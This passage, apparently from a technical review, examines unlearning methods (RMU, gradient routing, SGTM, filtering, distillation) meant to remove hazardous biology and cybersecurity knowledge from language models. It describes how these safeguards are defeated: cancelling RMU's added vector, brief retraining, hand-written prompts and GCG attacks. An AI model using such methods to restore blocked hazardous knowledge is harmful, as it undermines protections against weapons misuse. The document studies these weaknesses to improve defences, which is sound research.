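The sum runs over every part $u$ that receives the output of part $v$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary training, while setting $\alpha = 0$ stops the text from influencing anything behind that connection. A developer can let hazardous text change only a reserved group of neurons, then delete that group when training ends.

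Cloud and colleagues argue for routing hazardous text rather than simply leaving it out of the training data, because labels are never complete. They say routing can cope with the gaps through an effect they call absorption. Once the set-aside neurons have learned to predict labelled hazardous text, they also help to predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces the error on that text, so the rest of the model learns less from it. In one demonstration, they routed only the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, and afterwards the same entry was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

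*Gradient Routing* compared routing with RMU and data filtering on a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The aim was to make the model forget stories that mentioned forests or trees. When every such story was labelled, RMU raised the loss on them the most, but retraining on 64 of them undid most of the effect. Filtering held up best under retraining. Routing had seemed to hold up better than RMU, but the two were level after correcting for the general damage routing had done to the model. Routing beat filtering only when some of the stories were unlabelled, and it still made the model worse at other stories. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one respondent conceded that this version of routing "hurts performance a lot" and added that masking the weights' gradients directly worked much better.

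In a larger test that came closer to WMDP, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens (words and word parts) related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with brief ordinary training and then retrained it on two documents from WMDP's biology forget set. The loss on other documents from that set ended 0.182 higher than before deletion, compared with 0.032 on general text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the effect had spread beyond them. However, a rise of 0.182 increases perplexity by only about 20%, so the model was still far from ignorant of virology.

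Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the version that masks weights directly, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It sets aside some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Part of the model that reads it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as to be forgotten | All of it | Set-aside weights only |
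| Labelled as harmless | All but the set-aside weights | The rest only |
| Unlabelled | All of it | All |

The middle row trains the model to manage without the set-aside weights, so deleting them later does much less harm.

SGTM was used to remove biology knowledge from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge with SGTM than with either of two filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM needed about 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

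Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of an ordinary one. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens and the SGTM model 92 million. The filtered models needed 85 million and 92 million, so deleting the set-aside weights worked about as well as never training on the articles. Better tuning might have made RMU more resistant to retraining, but a sevenfold difference is large.

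This is the best evidence so far that removal lasts when it changes the right weights, although in this case the developers had put the knowledge in those weights themselves. It is not yet known whether the method works at the scale of current models, but less unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Both methods need a separate group of weights for each item a developer may want to delete, which becomes impractical for millions of items. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, let the groups overlap. Each MLP layer in their 1-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and 8,000 others called sinks. Each source of training text, such as a Wikipedia article, switches on 100 sinks, which a random-number generator seeded with the article's title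 picks. Two articles share one or two sinks on average.

Training sorts the facts without labels for where each one belongs. A fact found in only one article is steadily reinforced in that article's sinks, while updates from millions of other articles interfere with it in the shared neurons. The sinks therefore learn it sooner, which leaves the shared neurons little left to learn. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the shared neurons.

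To forget an article, the model runs with the sinks of the most similar other article switched on instead of the article's own. Ghosal and colleagues compared this model with one retrained without the article. In both, facts unique to the article disappeared, while facts that other articles shared or implied survived. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones. A second experiment used all the Harry Potter books. With its sinks for the books off, the model relearned them no faster than one that had never seen them, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning undid the effect of negative preference optimisation. Average accuracy on four general tests was 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

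Switching sinks off leaves their weights in place, so anyone with a copy of the model and the title of the article could switch them on again. A developer who publishes the weights would have to set the sinks to zero permanently, which uses up the pool. Each deletion removes on average 1.25% of the pool's remaining neurons, so only about 37% would remain after 80 deletions. In a hazardous domain, knowledge repeated across thousands of papers would settle in the shared neurons if each paper counted as a separate source, so the developer would have to treat the whole domain as one source, as with the Harry Potter books, and decide what belongs to it before training starts.

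## Does RMU remove knowledge or block access to it?

Someone who switches off a model's sinks knows what is still in the weights, but this is much harder to tell after RMU. A WMDP score near 25% is consistent with several internal states, and how much protection RMU offers depends on which one the model is in.

### Withheld, blocked or gone

Knowledge is withheld if the model could give the answer but doesn't, as happens after refusal training. It is blocked if the weights still contain the answer but the model cannot use it, whatever the prompt. It is gone if no method could recover the answer from the weights.

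| State | Test | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Question answering | A right answer shows that the knowledge is available. A wrong one fits all three states. |
| Blocked | Linear probes on activations, attacks through the prompt | Success shows that the knowledge is still within reach. Failure fits both blocked and gone. |
| Gone | Retraining, compared with a model that never had the knowledge | Faster recovery than in the comparison model suggests that the weights still held something. |

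Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of "gone". Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could guess from general knowledge. Imagine that the other year had been the true one and that the training data had said so. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. With $\theta$ for the weights after training, $U$ for the unlearning method and $Y$ for the answer, the condition is

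$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If both years were equally likely beforehand, the answer is worth one bit. Someone who could find the right year from the weights 90% of the time would have recovered at least 0.53 of that bit, even if the model itself never gave a date.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a model with billions of weights, so researchers test for the knowledge by trying to recover it. If they succeed without supplying the answer, the knowledge was still in the model, but a failed attempt doesn't prove it was removed, because a better one might succeed.

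### The case for removal

When Li and colleagues announced the first version of WMDP, they wrote that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", unlike safeguards that teach a model to refuse. They were describing CUT, but their later paper on RMU supports a similar claim with two tests.

In one test, Li and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right option from weighted sums of the entries in a model's activation. A probe can sometimes find an answer that is present in the activations but missing from the model's output. They trained probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of the unlearned models. Accuracy was only slightly better than chance throughout. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

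The other test was the GCG attack on Yi-34B, which ran for more than seven hours without success. Li and colleagues call this experiment qualitative, and it covered only two prompts, one from each domain. RMU's near-zero gradients alone could also explain the failure.

Li and colleagues conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it from the model". They therefore fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. This result comes from the first release of the method, so the model was presumably unlearned with CUT, not RMU. However, they draw the same conclusion about RMU, and later experiments support it. Fine-tuning after unlearning is outside their threat model.

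### What a large vector can hide

The RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues published shows fairly clearly how the method works. On hazardous prompts, its activations resemble the original model's until layer 7, the layer RMU targets, where their norm jumps because the altered MLPs add a large vector to the residual stream. The vector is much the same for every prompt in a domain, so it carries almost no meaning, and the model writes line breaks and disconnected words.

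Cancelling the added vector makes the model write coherently again and restores about 71% of the biology accuracy it had lost and 45% of the cybersecurity accuracy. For the scores in Li and colleagues' paper, that would raise biology accuracy from 31% to about 54% and cybersecurity accuracy from 28% to about 35%. A large part of RMU's effect on biology therefore comes from blocking access to knowledge the model still has.

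The rest of the lost accuracy is harder to explain. RMU's code changes only the down-projection of each MLP, the same matrix that ROME edits. The neurons that respond to virology still respond to it, but they now add the meaningless vector where they may once have added something useful. If so, RMU has overwritten some of the knowledge stored in those layers. Preliminary checks were inconclusive. Cancelling one average vector may also leave some of the disturbance in place, in which case 71% and 45% understate how much knowledge RMU blocks rather than removes.

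A small example shows how such a vector can defeat a probe without changing any stored fact. Suppose that two questions produce the activations $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$. A later layer rescales its input to length 1, then uses the first entry to look up one answer and the second entry to look up another. Each question retrieves its own answer with strength 1. Now add $(0,0,100)$ to both activations. After rescaling they are about

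$$(0.03,\ 0,\ 1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0,\ 0.03,\ 1)$$

and each answer comes back with strength 0.03. In a real model, other variation could easily drown out a signal that weak, so a probe after this layer might find nothing. Yet the layer's weights are the same as before, and would return both answers at full strength if the added vector disappeared.

Li and colleagues also trained their probes on only about 640 questions, half of WMDP-Bio, while an activation in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 entries. A probe with so many more weights than training examples can fit those examples and still do badly on new questions, even when the activations contain some information about the answer.

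Deeb and Roger make the more basic objection that a probe reads activations and cannot detect knowledge that is present only in the weights. They point to RMU models, on which probes get low accuracy even though other researchers extracted hazardous knowledge from one with hand-written prompts. The success of those prompts also weakens the evidence from GCG, because an automated attack can fail where a person succeeds.

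### Testing the weights by retraining

The recovery of Mistral's cybersecurity score is also ambiguous. The model was retrained on text about cybersecurity, so it might have learned the material again rather than regained access to it. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. After unlearning all the facts, they retrain the model on some and test it on the rest. If the model had lost the remaining facts, this retraining should not bring them back.

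They applied this test to Llama 3 8B with dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They compared RMU with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, using settings that reduced accuracy on the knowledge to be kept by no more than 5%. For every method, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts the model had learned in its main training.

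Their measure is generous to the attacker in one respect. It divides the unlearned model's accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining, without subtracting what guessing would achieve. If the original scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, and the share of the margin above chance would be

$$\frac{52.8 - 25}{60 - 25} \approx 79\%$$

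Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge through retraining. Their result is the strongest evidence that RMU hides more knowledge than it removes, because the retraining text did not contain the answers.

They also tested invented birthdays that the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning, and found that such facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. This is a reason for caution about the experiments with planted knowledge, including those that support precise localization, because models may store planted facts differently from what they learned in their main training.

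In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang and colleagues similarly report that retraining on hazardous biology also restored some cybersecurity knowledge in models treated with variants of representation misdirection. Biology papers do not teach how to find flaws in software, so the models must still have had that knowledge. Retraining on text unrelated to either domain did not restore it. Most likely, the same mechanism blocked access to knowledge in both domains, and undoing it for one partly undid it for the other.

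*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the fragility of unlearning to changes in the dominant components of a model's activations, roughly the few directions in which they vary most. Retraining easily reverses these changes, while changes to the minor components are more persistent. RMU fits this description well, since most of what it adds is one very large vector. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning, targets the minor components and substantially reduces recovery on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. This reduction does not show whether the knowledge has been removed or is only harder to access.

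### How fast a truly ignorant model learns

Deeb and Roger point out that the amount of retraining an unlearned model needs to regain its score, which many researchers report on its own, means little without a reliable comparison. A model that regains its score after 100 steps might have kept the knowledge throughout, or it might have lost it and relearned it quickly.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. (They are a different group from Lee, Hwang and colleagues, who planted knowledge in chosen weights.) They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten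 Korean.

When both models were trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The researchers found the same with arithmetic, where the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division. Training the bilingual model to match the outputs of a model that didn't know Korean had not removed its knowledge of Korean. This is a problem for judging unlearning by question answering, because the match was about as close as any unlearning method that acts on outputs could hope to achieve.

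A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same English-only outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Since it behaved like the originally bilingual model before learning Korean, the difference in how quickly the two learned it must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still contained.

This suggests a way to turn a block into something closer to removal. A developer can unlearn a model and then distil it, which means training a new network to copy its outputs. The new network reproduces the model's failures on the unlearned material, along with its other behaviour, but doesn't inherit its weights. Lee and colleagues found that distillation made RMU more resistant to relearning too. On arithmetic, though, RMU worked less well than a method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain. Before distillation, RMU left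 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and 62% on the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the other method.

Training a new network costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, called UNDO, starts from weights

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ are the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. A weight of 2 becomes 0.8 plus noise when $\alpha = 0.6$. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned one. At its strongest setting on the small models, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The cost would still be high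 for a large model, but developers often distil large models into cheaper ones anyway, and could unlearn first.

For larger models, the results without distillation are discouraging. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared existing unlearning methods, including RMU and ELM, on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none prevented the model from relearning WMDP's biology. In the fastest case, the RMU model needed an average of 23 training steps to pass 60%, while a model without unlearning needed 10. *BLADE* (August 2026) presents a method that did far better than RMU at making models forget invented authors, with a combined score of 0.97 against 0.43 on one test, but its performance also dropped after retraining.

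Slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, either. Rosati and colleagues introduce SpecDef, which rescales parts of a model's weights and adds layers that compensate, so the model's answers stay practically the same. Ordinary fine-tuning then breaks the model instead of teaching it anything. SpecDef removes no knowledge, but it would do extremely well on a test that measured only relearning. Slow relearning is therefore good evidence that knowledge is gone only if the method wasn't designed to slow down training. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of defences like SpecDef by making the model larger.

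### Models that never had the knowledge

If unlearning mostly fails to make a model like one that never learned the material, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, mainly tested this approach. It is also the source of the earlier result on how much of a WMDP score comes from test-taking.

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list technical terms from WMDP's biology forget set. Any training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. The strict filter discarded all suspect documents, which made up 8.4% of the total in the main phase of training. The looser filter did the same in that phase, but in the final phase it used a trained classifier to check suspect documents and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs and added less than 1% to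 the compute used for training.

All the models had the same architecture and settings and trained on 550 billion tokens each, so differences between them must come from the filtering. This is a much cleaner comparison than most unlearning studies can make. O'Brien and colleagues explain on EleutherAI's blog that few public groups can afford to train such models from scratch, and that companies that can afford it have reasons to keep their methods private.

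They then retrained the models on the papers in the forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but remained below the unfiltered one. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small fraction of that training. Even retraining on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed earlier methods by more than a factor of ten.

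This comparison did not include RMU, but Shilov and colleagues tested it in a much smaller experiment on Wikipedia biology. Their filtered models needed six to seven times as much retraining text as the RMU model. Together, the two studies make it likely that filtering would also withstand more retraining than RMU at the larger size.

Rosati and colleagues' results look less favourable to filtering. In their fastest case, the model with the strict filter passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions after an average of 126 steps, more than five times as many as the RMU model took but far fewer than 10,000. But the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 53%, so a filtered model at 60% had done more than recover what the filter removed. It had learned some new biology, become better at answering the questions, or both.

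Even 10,000 steps might not be enough protection. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They put more hope in the difficulty of collecting good text, citing the $200,000 spent on WMDP. But that sum also paid for the questions and expert reviews, and the biology forget set consists of published papers. Collecting truly dangerous material might be much harder, though nobody has measured how much harder or how much text an attacker would need.

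O'Brien and colleagues also tried something closer to fact editing. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and mixed the results into the last phase of training, hoping that a model trained on falsehoods would be harder to retrain than one that simply lacked the knowledge. The false papers made little difference, and often raised the score. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it guess, and that rewriting them one at a time did not teach it a coherent set of falsehoods.

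Models trained on filtered data can still use hazardous text in the prompt. When questions came with abstracts, these models did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, resisted this because it disrupts the model whenever hazardous material appears, whatever its source. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood retraining together with hazardous text in the prompt.

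### Whether a block is enough

O'Brien and colleagues cite public statements from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and other developers that they filter harmful content out of training data. One example is OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a model with public weights. They report that none of these documents gives precise details of what the company removed, how much it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a commercial filter has an effect like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

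RMU gives little protection against anyone who can fine-tune a model once its weights are public. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, notes that nobody can withdraw all the existing copies.

Li and colleagues had in mind a model served through an interface. A user who can only send text cannot cancel a vector or retrain a layer. If a customer fine-tunes the model, applying RMU afterwards should be practical, since it takes at most a few hundred batches. Knowledge that remains in the weights may not matter if nobody outside the company can reach it. Blocking access can also be better than removing knowledge when the model can use search, if RMU disrupts the reading of hazardous text as circuit breaking does.

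This is a good answer to the retraining results, but not to the hand-written prompts, which succeeded through the same access an ordinary user has. Li and colleagues argued for unlearning on the grounds that a jailbroken model would have nothing to reveal, which is true only if the knowledge is gone. If it is blocked, a jailbreak has to get past the block, just as it has to get past a refusal. RMU may well be harder to get past, but it is then one safeguard among several, and the company needs to keep testing it against new prompts.

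Removal could also help a company make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues note that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be good evidence that a model can't help with a weapon, which could support such a case. RMU can't currently provide that evidence. A company that relies on it also has to keep the model's weights secret, because anyone who stole them could restore much of the missing knowledge with brief retraining.

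## How much harmless knowledge is lost

RMU also makes a model worse at answering some harmless questions, whether it removes knowledge or only blocks it. Removal is precise if the model loses only the hazardous knowledge and keeps even the harmless knowledge that most resembles it. A good average on a broad test is weak evidence of precision. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if they all count equally, a model whose virology score falls from 52% to chance, with no change in other subjects, loses less than half a percentage point overall.

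The neighbourhood score used in fact editing is a better guide to how much harmless knowledge is lost, because it tests the facts most like the edited one. It showed that plain fine-tuning wrote every new fact successfully but damaged many similar facts.

The damage also depends on which fact an editor deletes. In *The Curse of Popularity*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on invented facts about 200 entities, so the researchers knew everything the models had learned. They used ROME to delete one fact at a time, changing its answer to a special "deleted" entity, and then retested all the facts. When a few entities had far more connections than the rest, as in the real world, the correlation between an entity's number of connections and the damage from deleting one of its facts was between 0.75 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.30 when connections were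 spread evenly.

The worst single deletion lowered accuracy over all facts by 1.1 percentage points, and the average one by less than 0.1. The paper's word, "catastrophic", is strong for losses this small, but each came from deleting only one fact. The losses probably occurred because every sentence in the training data began with its subject. ROME's key for a subject was therefore the same whatever relation followed, and changing the value could disturb everything the model knew about that subject. Virology has many popular entities, such as influenza, which appears both in papers on making viruses more dangerous and in advice about vaccination.

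### RMU subject by subject

Li and colleagues report scores for the MMLU subjects closest to their two targets. For Zephyr-7B, the share of the above-chance score that RMU removed in virology is

$$\frac{52.4 - 25.9}{52.4 - 25} \approx 97\%$$

and the same calculation gives the last column of this table:

| Test | Before | After RMU | Above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 63.7 | 31.2 | 84% |
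| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.0 | 28.2 | 83% |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 50% |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 11% |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 4% |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 3% |

By this measure, the model lost more of its introductory virology (97%) than of the hazardous biology (84%). The difference may be due to sampling error, since MMLU has only 166 virology questions, but RMU clearly lowered performance on the harmless subject too. The two larger models show the same pattern. Yi-34B's virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is below chance, and it lost 64% of its above-chance score in computer security. Mixtral lost somewhat less, 63% of its above-chance score in virology and 40% in computer security.

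RMU was still more precise than the older methods. Zephyr-7B lost half of its above-chance score in college biology after SSD, which shrinks selected weights, compared with 11% after RMU. But Li and colleagues wanted to separate knowledge by how dangerous it is, and RMU separated it by topic. It removed ordinary virology because that subject is close to the forget set, and spared cell biology and databases because they are far from it.

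The same thing happened when Li and colleagues tried RMU on harmless school and university subjects. Unlearning international and professional law removed 91% of the above-chance score on those subjects, but it also cut jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%, a loss of 74% of its above-chance score. Unlearning economics did less damage to econometrics, which lost 21%. Unlearning physics lowered mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%. Li and colleagues describe this as a small variation, but the mathematics score was already close to chance, and the drop removed 56% of its margin above chance.

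### Between the target and everything else

A forget score and an MMLU average leave out most of the knowledge that lies between the unlearning target and general knowledge. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of it is lost. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, ranked Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic, and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions about each article, nearly 353,000 questions in all. They then plotted the loss of accuracy against distance from the target topic.

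Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU and ELM, and all of them did the most damage near the target. For most methods accuracy recovered further away, but gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance. Each method had its own curve of accuracy against distance, which stayed nearly the same when they repeated the test on other models. The distances are rough, however. For example, the article closest to the herbicide Agent Orange was about an album of that name.

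Accuracy fell much less on questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods had unlearned only the exact items used in training. That can't explain RMU's result, because RMU doesn't train on the questions. A likelier reason is that RMU normally uses Wikipedia as its retain text, so questions written from Wikipedia cover the kind of material it best preserves. RMU did reduce Zephyr-7B to roughly chance accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, which don't come from Wikipedia.

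A model can also answer a harmless question correctly when it is asked alone but fail when text about a hazardous topic comes before it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4%. In another example, the model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it answered "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed a preface about a biosecurity review.

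This is unsurprising because attention can carry the disturbance from hazardous words to the harmless ones that follow. This may help stop someone with harmful intent who pastes a dangerous paper into the prompt, but it would also make the model useless to a biosecurity reviewer who does the same.

Ling and colleagues' own method, RA², tries to avoid the problem by using a set of typical activations from retained text. It finds those nearest to each hazardous token and trains the token's activation to point in their average direction. At a similar strength of forgetting, accuracy after a WMDP question was 43.0%, down from 56.6%. So about half of RMU's loss on this test was avoidable, though the remaining loss is large.

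### The choice of retain text

Li and colleagues attribute RMU's imprecision to its use of Wikipedia as retain text. They had preferred Wikipedia because text closer in subject to the hazardous knowledge risked reteaching it. They released their unused retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, hoping that later methods could make better use of them.

Chen and colleagues tested that choice when they introduced SRMU. In their comparison, more than a fifth of the words in the harmless biology text also appeared in the hazardous text, and more than a quarter in computing. With this text in place of Wikipedia, Zephyr-7B's scores changed as follows:

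| Method and retain text | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU, Wikipedia | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| RMU, same subject | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| SRMU, Wikipedia | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| SRMU, same subject | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

RMU worked less well when the retain text was closer to the hazardous text. The model kept most of its hazardous knowledge because the forget and retain losses pulled similar activations towards different targets. It also lost more general knowledge, probably because biology and computing text does little to protect knowledge of history or law.

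SRMU coped better, removing 67% of the above-chance biology score where RMU removed 41%. Its most successful version calculates the importance of each entry of the activation as

$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $v_f$ and $v_r$ are the entry's average values on forget and retain text, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An entry that averages 3 on hazardous text and 1 on harmless text gets 1.39, and one with the opposite averages gets 0.29. After SRMU divides by the largest value, these become 1 and 0.21, so the first entry gets a target about five times as large.

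This weighting seems to matter more than SRMU's other change, a target direction made of random plus and minus ones. MMLU fell to 51.7% without the weighting, but with it, a random direction like RMU's worked almost as well as SRMU's own. A target of all plus ones cut MMLU to 28.8%. That is odd, because RMU's random vectors point in roughly the same direction, so the target's length may have caused the drop.

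Chen and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score, so the results don't show whether SRMU prevented any loss of knowledge in virology or computer security. Scores on those two subjects would most directly test its selectivity.

### Dual use and vetted users

Better training text cannot prevent every loss of useful knowledge, because some knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. Li and colleagues give the example of software that detects unusual network activity. Understanding it helps defenders notice intruders, but it also helps intruders make their activity look normal. They think most cybersecurity knowledge is like this, whereas some biology, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little use in medicine or defence. They therefore expected WMDP's biology part to be a better guide than its cybersecurity part to what a model should unlearn.

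RMU had the opposite result on Zephyr-7B, where it damaged knowledge of ordinary virology more than computer security. A field may contain knowledge that is safe to lose, but a method still has to find it inside the model. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the damage to vocabulary and reasoning that hazardous and harmless tasks share. It proposes running harmless questions from the same field through the model, identifying the main directions of the resulting activations, and leaving those directions alone during unlearning.

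Li and colleagues propose to address dual use by letting approved users keep the original model. The company providing it would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend, much as banks do. OpenAI had set a precedent by giving some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards.

Giving approved users access to the original model would help established specialists most. The virology that Zephyr-7B lost was introductory, and the students, nurses and worried parents who ask introductory questions are unlikely to apply for special access. The arrangement also can't work for a model with public weights, because publishing the original would defeat the purpose. A company that keeps both versions still has a dangerous model to guard, so its protection depends on identity checks and security as well as on unlearning.

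### Avoiding damage instead of repairing it

RMU makes a disruptive change and relies on its retain loss to limit the harm. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, argue that a trained model's weights are already close to their best values, which makes damage expensive to repair. Their method, disruption masking, allows a weight to change only if the change would help on retained text too. With $g_u$ as the weight's gradient for unlearning and $g_r$ as its gradient for retained text, the update uses

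$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A weight with $g_u = 0.4$ and $g_r = 0.1$ changes, while one with $g_u = 0.4$ and $g_r = -0.2$ does not. The method uses a running average of $g_r$ to avoid depending on a single batch.

In addition to using this mask, MUDMAN keeps the unlearning steps at a constant size and calculates them on a copy of the model that keeps relearning the unwanted material. The copy exposes knowledge that the main model still has but no longer uses. After retraining, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also simulates attacks, and the mask accounted for most of the gain. The largest model tested had only 1 billion parameters.

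These experiments provide little evidence about whether unlearning spares harmless knowledge close to the hazardous material. Sondej and colleagues allowed MMLU accuracy to fall by at most one point, but they left out the biology and health questions, where most of the collateral damage should appear. Their forget set was general molecular biology, most of which is harmless. In a discussion of their progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, one of the researchers agreed that the drop in WMDP accuracy was underwhelming and mainly blamed the method's lack of selectivity.

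The successor to disruption masking, described in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), filters the activations and gradients used to compute weight changes. When Sondej and Yang trained a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris, the update also affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. A model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting what a capital is, or even that a noun should follow "is", and either change would make "Madrid" less likely too.

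For one token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of the incoming activation $a$ and the gradient $g$ at the matrix's output. The overlap between the updates for two facts is therefore

$$\cos(\text{update}_1, \text{update}_2) = \cos(a_1, a_2)\,\cos(g_1, g_2)$$

Suppose the France prompt has the activation $(10, 1, 0)$ and the Spain prompt has $(10, 0, 1)$. The first entry represents what the prompts share, and the cosine similarity of the two activations is 0.99. If we set that entry to zero, the activations become $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, their cosine similarity is 0, and forgetting one fact no longer affects the other.

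In real activations, the shared part is spread across entries. CIR estimates it as the average activation plus the 24 directions in which activations vary most across the forget text. It removes these from the activations, does the same with 36 directions for the gradients, and computes the update from what is left. The assumption is that whatever many texts share is not specific to any hazardous fact.

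Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped CIR as soon as its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, gradient difference and circuit breaking lowered accuracy by at most one point, so Sondej and Yang allowed those two methods a rise of 3%. They then retrained each model on other facts from the same field. The drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was about 80 times as large for CIR as for the better baseline in biology, and 30 times as large in cybersecurity. These multiples are so large partly because the baselines had almost no lasting effect. The comparison did not include RMU.

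The experiments also link the precision of unlearning to its durability. In 50 runs, forgetting that occurred before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived retraining, but most later forgetting did not. Sondej and Yang suggest that an imprecise method breaks general representations that hazardous and harmless facts share. An attacker who retrains the model on harmless biology would then repair those representations and restore the hazardous facts. This would explain why Deeb and Roger could restore facts by training on unrelated ones. If Sondej and Yang are right, developers have a reason to preserve harmless virology knowledge even when their only goal is to prevent misuse.

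CIR gets much of its precision from its data. A language model wrote three short sentences for each WMDP question, stating the fact with as little other text as possible. RMU's forget set, by contrast, consists of whole papers, and its loss treats every token in them as hazardous, including the ordinary biology. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that covering biology and cybersecurity properly would take orders of magnitude more facts, and that publishing such a collection would be a security risk. Their method therefore has the same problem that led Li and colleagues away from lists of facts. Sondej and Yang also report no score for ordinary virology.

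### Whether entanglement causes the damage

The selective methods are all based on the assumption that collateral damage comes from entanglement, the internal structure that hazardous and harmless knowledge share. Earlier evidence for this came from changing the data or the unlearning method, which can affect the result for reasons other than entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data and method fixed and changed the model in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026).

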